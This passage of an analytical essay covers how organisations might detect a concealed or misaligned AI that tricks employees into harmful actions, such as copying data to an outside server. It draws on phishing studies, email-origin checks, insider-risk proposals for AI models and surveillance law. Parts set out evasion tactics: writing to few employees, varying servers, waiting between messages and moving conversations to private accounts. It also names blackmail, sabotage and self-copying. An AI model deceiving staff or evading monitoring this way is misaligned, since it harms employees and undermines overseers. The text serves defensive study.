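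A well-informed deceiver leaves fewer signs. As the emails became more personalized, the share of responses in which participants said they would click rose from 32% to 43%. Among the other responses, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% to 28%, so reports fell from about 25% of all responses to 16%. An AI assistant that reads the office's mail would have far more information about the administrator than GPT-4o had about these participants.

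About half of the responses that rejected the link were decisions to investigate further. Investigating could protect the administrator if she calls her manager, but the Arup employee also investigated and ended up on a call with impostors. The responses also recorded only what people said they would do, and Hofling's hospital experiment gives good reason to distrust such statements.

### Comparing requests across employees

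Suppose four administrators in different departments each receive a request to copy a dataset to a partner's server. Each message names the right manager and a real project, and each administrator has permission to make the copy. But all four messages give the same new server, even though the projects are unrelated. An analyst could study any one of these employees for a month without finding the pattern, because finding it requires comparing the requests.

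Comparison can also reduce false alarms. Imagine 20 administrators, each with a 5% chance of receiving a genuine request involving a new server in any given week. A rule that flags every such request produces about 52 false alarms a year. A rule that waits until at least four administrators receive one in the same week has a false-alarm probability of

P(4 or more of 20) ≈ 1.6% a week

or less than one false alarm a year, and it still catches any deceiver who writes to four of them within a week. The calculation assumes that genuine requests arrive independently, which they often don't. A new joint project could send half the office to the same new server on Monday morning, so an analyst would still have to find out whether the project is real.

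Comparing requests is better than comparing transfers, because a request leaves a record even when the employee refuses it. If someone sends the same message to four administrators and only one obeys, the mail system will contain all four suspicious requests, while the transfer log will show only a single copy that looks ordinary.

The best evidence for comparison comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study at a large company. The company sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees and gave over 21,000 a button for reporting suspicious mail. In the last five months, staff submitted 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns containing 28,830 emails. One employee's report could therefore have protected many colleagues who had noticed nothing.

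The reports also came quickly. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees in a company of 1,000 were targeted, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and at least one report would probably arrive within five minutes. That is fast enough to warn most of the others, but an administrator who acts on the email immediately may already have made her copy.

Results for mass phishing don't carry over easily to a deceiver who writes to one or two people. Employees who used computers frequently in varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails. If each of five recipients independently has a 22% chance of reporting a false request, the chance of at least one report is

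1 − 0.78^5 ≈ 71%

The figure is only 22% with a single recipient, and a request that looks like it comes from her manager would presumably arouse less suspicion than a phishing email. A concealed AI could also use a different server for each target and wait a month between messages. Analysts could compare requests over a longer period, but they would then also collect many more genuine requests.

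Even so, a deceiver who avoids comparison by approaching fewer employees is less likely to succeed. In the earlier example of 100 approaches, each with a 1% chance of success, approaching only three employees would cut the AI's overall chance from 63% to about 3%. The restriction matters much less if nearly everyone would obey, as Hofling's nurses did.

### Where the instruction came from

The administrator sees her manager's name on the message, but the security office can also check where it came from. Mail systems can test whether the sending server was authorized to send mail for the address shown. A copy in the manager's sent folder suggests that the message left his real account, and login records may show where someone was using that account. A message from an impostor's outside address will often fail these checks, however well it imitates the manager.

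The tests are less useful if the impostor has taken over the manager's account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined 113 million emails from 92 organizations for phishing sent from hijacked employee accounts. Some of the organizations were chosen at random, and about 14% of those experienced at least one such attack within seven months. Some attackers replied to recipients who asked whether the email was genuine, so replying to a suspicious message is a poor way to verify it.

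Ho and colleagues built a detector that checks how many people receive an email, whether those people usually receive mail together, whether it contains phrases common in phishing, and how rare its links are. In the test data, it found 96 of 110 known attacks, or 87%. Only 23% of its alerts were real attacks, but false alarms averaged less than one per organization per month. These results are excellent for an ordinary security office.

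The detector would probably miss the administrator's message, which has one recipient, contains no link and comes from someone who writes to her every day. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss narrowly targeted attacks. They add that its true detection rate may be below 87%, because nobody can count attacks that neither employees nor software noticed.

The writing in a message is unlikely to reveal that an AI wrote it. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails from inside the organization worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

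Suppose next that the manager uses an authorized AI assistant, which sends the false request from his account. The account is genuine, the assistant has permission to use it, and the records may even show correctly that the assistant wrote the message. But the security office needs to know whether the manager asked for the transfer, and it can't tell that from the message.

AI authorship could become an even weaker clue if managers routinely use AI to write their requests. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) explores how managers and workers imagine "manager clone agents", AI systems that stand in for a manager at work. If an AI writes every false request but only 5% of genuine ones, AI authorship has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the share of genuine requests written by AI rises to 80%, the ratio falls to 1.25. An analyst who then treated AI authorship as suspicious would mostly investigate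 genuine requests.

The security office could instead ask the manager to confirm certain requests, much as Clorox's rules required an email to the employee and the employee's manager after a password reset. This tests the false belief that the deception depends on. It doesn't work if the manager approves a long list of requests without reading them, or if the assistant that sent the false request also answers the manager's email. The security office therefore has to ask him through a channel the assistant doesn't control, such as by phone or in person.

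Checking where an instruction came from is less useful when an AI hides only its purpose, as in Dassanayake and colleagues' example. But a record of every proposal the AI made would let a reviewer see that the proposals together gave it far more access than anyone had agreed to at the start.

### Treating the AI system as the insider

If a concealed AI is working inside the organization, the AI is the insider that most needs checking. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should extend its insider-risk measures to AI models, because models in sensitive government work now have an insider's authorized access and can use it to do damage.

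The access they describe is already extensive. AI models run on some of the Pentagon's classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had over 1.3 million users. A classified network with no outside connection still blocks a stranger's emails, but there may now be an AI inside the network that could send messages.

Most existing rules cover only people. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the web version of the memorandum, cites a 2017 defense law and a Defense Department instruction that refer to "a person", and contractor security rules that define an insider as "personnel". An insider-threat office could reasonably conclude from this wording that it isn't responsible for a misbehaving AI.

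Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt four existing measures to AI models: common criteria for granting access, continuous vetting, early intervention and activity monitoring. This would mean trying to provoke harmful behavior in tests that resemble a model's intended work, then continuing to check the model after deployment. The government would also define which behavior disqualifies a model from access and how to withdraw that access. Employers can monitor what their AI systems do, including the instructions those systems send to staff, much as they monitor employees.

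Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, look more closely at which personnel checks have an equivalent for AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's personnel-security authority, and Sarah Mercer works on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They divide security measures into those applied before an organization trusts someone, those applied afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and risk management. The table gives their main comparisons and a judgment of how well each fits.

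| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work history | Developer's description of the model; tests before use | Fair |
| Criminal record | Reputation, or a register of past misbehavior if someone created one | Weak |
| Debts, travel and criminal associates | Quality of the training data | Poor |
| Mental health | Signs that performance is getting worse | Poor |
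| Limits on access, monitoring and reporting channels | The same measures | Good |
| Discipline | Taking the system out of service | Fair, but nobody has settled who is accountable |

The checks that carry over best to AI systems are those that limit or record conduct. Debts, travel and associates mean little for an AI, and they are also the parts of a vetting file that reveal least about a deceived employee. An employer can test an AI system much faster than a person, running many automated tests in perhaps a day.

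The results may still be hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues caution that an AI that misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so at work. A model could also behave well in the test and badly at work. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer observe that security staff struggle to identify valid early warning signs even in people, and that knowing what to look for in an AI is harder still.

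Martin and Mercer anticipate something close to the administrator's case. They suggest that an AI might persuade a systems manager to give it more access by claiming that it can't otherwise do its job. They also warn that people may come to trust a system that is nearly always right and so miss a very damaging lie.

Pistillo and colleagues give less attention to the deception of employees. They count cleared personnel among the resources that AI models can reach, but the main harms they list are whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage and self-copying. Blackmail works through employees, but the victim knows she is under pressure. A monitoring system designed around this list might flag an AI that tried to transfer a dataset but ignore one that asked an administrator to transfer it.

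*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a similar omission in a research exercise that compared a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) with British guidance on insider risk. The safety case covered sabotage but not the influence an AI might have over employees. The comparison also raised the issue of unwitting collaboration between people and AI. This modestly supports borrowing from personnel security, since the older guidance helped reviewers notice a danger that the AI specialists had left out.

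Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Martin and Mercer's comparison shows several differences that affect which checks would work. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behavior, so it has an interest in a policy that calls for more testing. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposals, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI.

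An employer also can't vet AI systems it doesn't know about. If a foreign intelligence service runs the AI that writes to the administrator, her agency can't test it, limit its access or shut it down. Checks on AI systems are therefore most useful against a misaligned assistant inside the organization, which is also the deceiver that is hardest to expose by checking where messages come from.

### What the changes would cost

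Looking for signs of targeting would bring more innocent people to the security office's attention, for the reasons given in the earlier false-alarm calculation. Lain and colleagues counted the false alarms among phishing reports. Apart from the simulated emails, staff reported 7,191 messages in 15 months, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, leaving human administrators with about 1.5 a day.

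A program that looked for false instructions would need more human work per report. Software can check whether a link leads to a dangerous website, but it can't easily check whether a manager wanted a file copied. Someone has to ask the manager, who may lose patience with repeated questions.

Checking origins and comparing requests also requires reading a great deal of private correspondence. In Ho and colleagues' test data, the detector scanned about 900,000 emails for every attack it found. The organizations gave permission to use their employees' mailboxes, which doesn't mean each employee agreed. Agencies already capture the full content of messages on classified networks, so they would mainly change what analysts look for. A company that keeps only basic logs would have to collect much more.

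The law limits some of this collection. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews US rules, which vary by state. New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, while most states don't. Employers can generally monitor their own systems, but New York, Maine and Illinois restrict demands for access to employees' personal accounts. State laws also differ on whether recording a phone call requires consent from one party or all of them.

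These limits matter if the AI contacts the administrator outside her employer's systems. She can show the security office a message on her personal account, but the office may have no right to demand access. In one New York case, a federal court found that an employer had violated the Stored Communications Act by reading an employee's personal email without authorization. A deceiver who moves the conversation to a private account therefore avoids the monitoring software and gains some legal protection.

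European regulators have fined companies for excessive surveillance. Gelman and colleagues describe a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business, which had used data from handheld scanners to track workers' productivity. Regulators also fined the clothing company H&M about €35 million for keeping records of German employees' health and family problems. An employer trying to identify staff whose stress might make them easier to deceive would be tempted to collect similar information.

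Surveillance could also weaken the employee reporting on which the other checks depend. Gelman and colleagues argue that excessive monitoring damages trust, but they cite no measurement of the effect on reports. A rough calculation shows how large the loss would have to be. Suppose that staff report 20% of deceptions and that monitoring independently catches 5%. Together they catch

1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%

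If more intrusive monitoring catches 10% of deceptions but makes staff reluctant to talk, so that they report only 12%, the total caught falls to about 21%. With these numbers, the extra monitoring is worthwhile only if the reporting rate stays above about 15.6%.

### Would a supportive program cost less?

Defenders of insider-threat programs can reply that much of this harm depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the administrator's day if an analyst calls and asks, "Did you check this with your manager?", but she may lose a promotion if the analyst opens a secret inquiry into her loyalty. A program that explains its monitoring and treats honest mistakes leniently should also receive more reports from employees, since those who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

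Lain and colleagues provide some support for this view. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than employees who got no such feedback. Reporting also stayed steady throughout the 15-month study, with no sign of fatigue.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because only people who had reported a malicious email could receive the praise, while the other group included some who had reported only harmless messages. People who are good at spotting phishing may report more of it with or without praise. The study also didn't compare lenient and strict penalties, so it is little help in predicting what the administrator would do after realizing that she had made a harmful copy.

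In a related argument for openness, Gelman and colleagues suggest that telling employees about monitoring may make them more alert to risks and reduce unintentional harm. This is plausible, but they leave the question to future research.

Training meant to help employees spot deception can also backfire. The company in Lain and colleagues' study showed half of the participants a page of voluntary training whenever they fell for a simulated email. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other group. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. An administrator who believes that her employer filters out false requests may be less inclined to question one that gets through.

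Simple warnings worked better. Participants who saw a short notice that an email looked suspicious were less likely to click or take a dangerous action, and a longer notice that listed the reasons worked no better. A similar notice could appear when the administrator opens a request to send data to a new server, telling her to phone her manager before copying the data, without accusing her of anything. But the company put its warnings only on simulated phishing emails, so participants may have learned that a warning always meant a fake. If the notice also appeared on every genuine request for a new server, the administrator might soon stop reading it.
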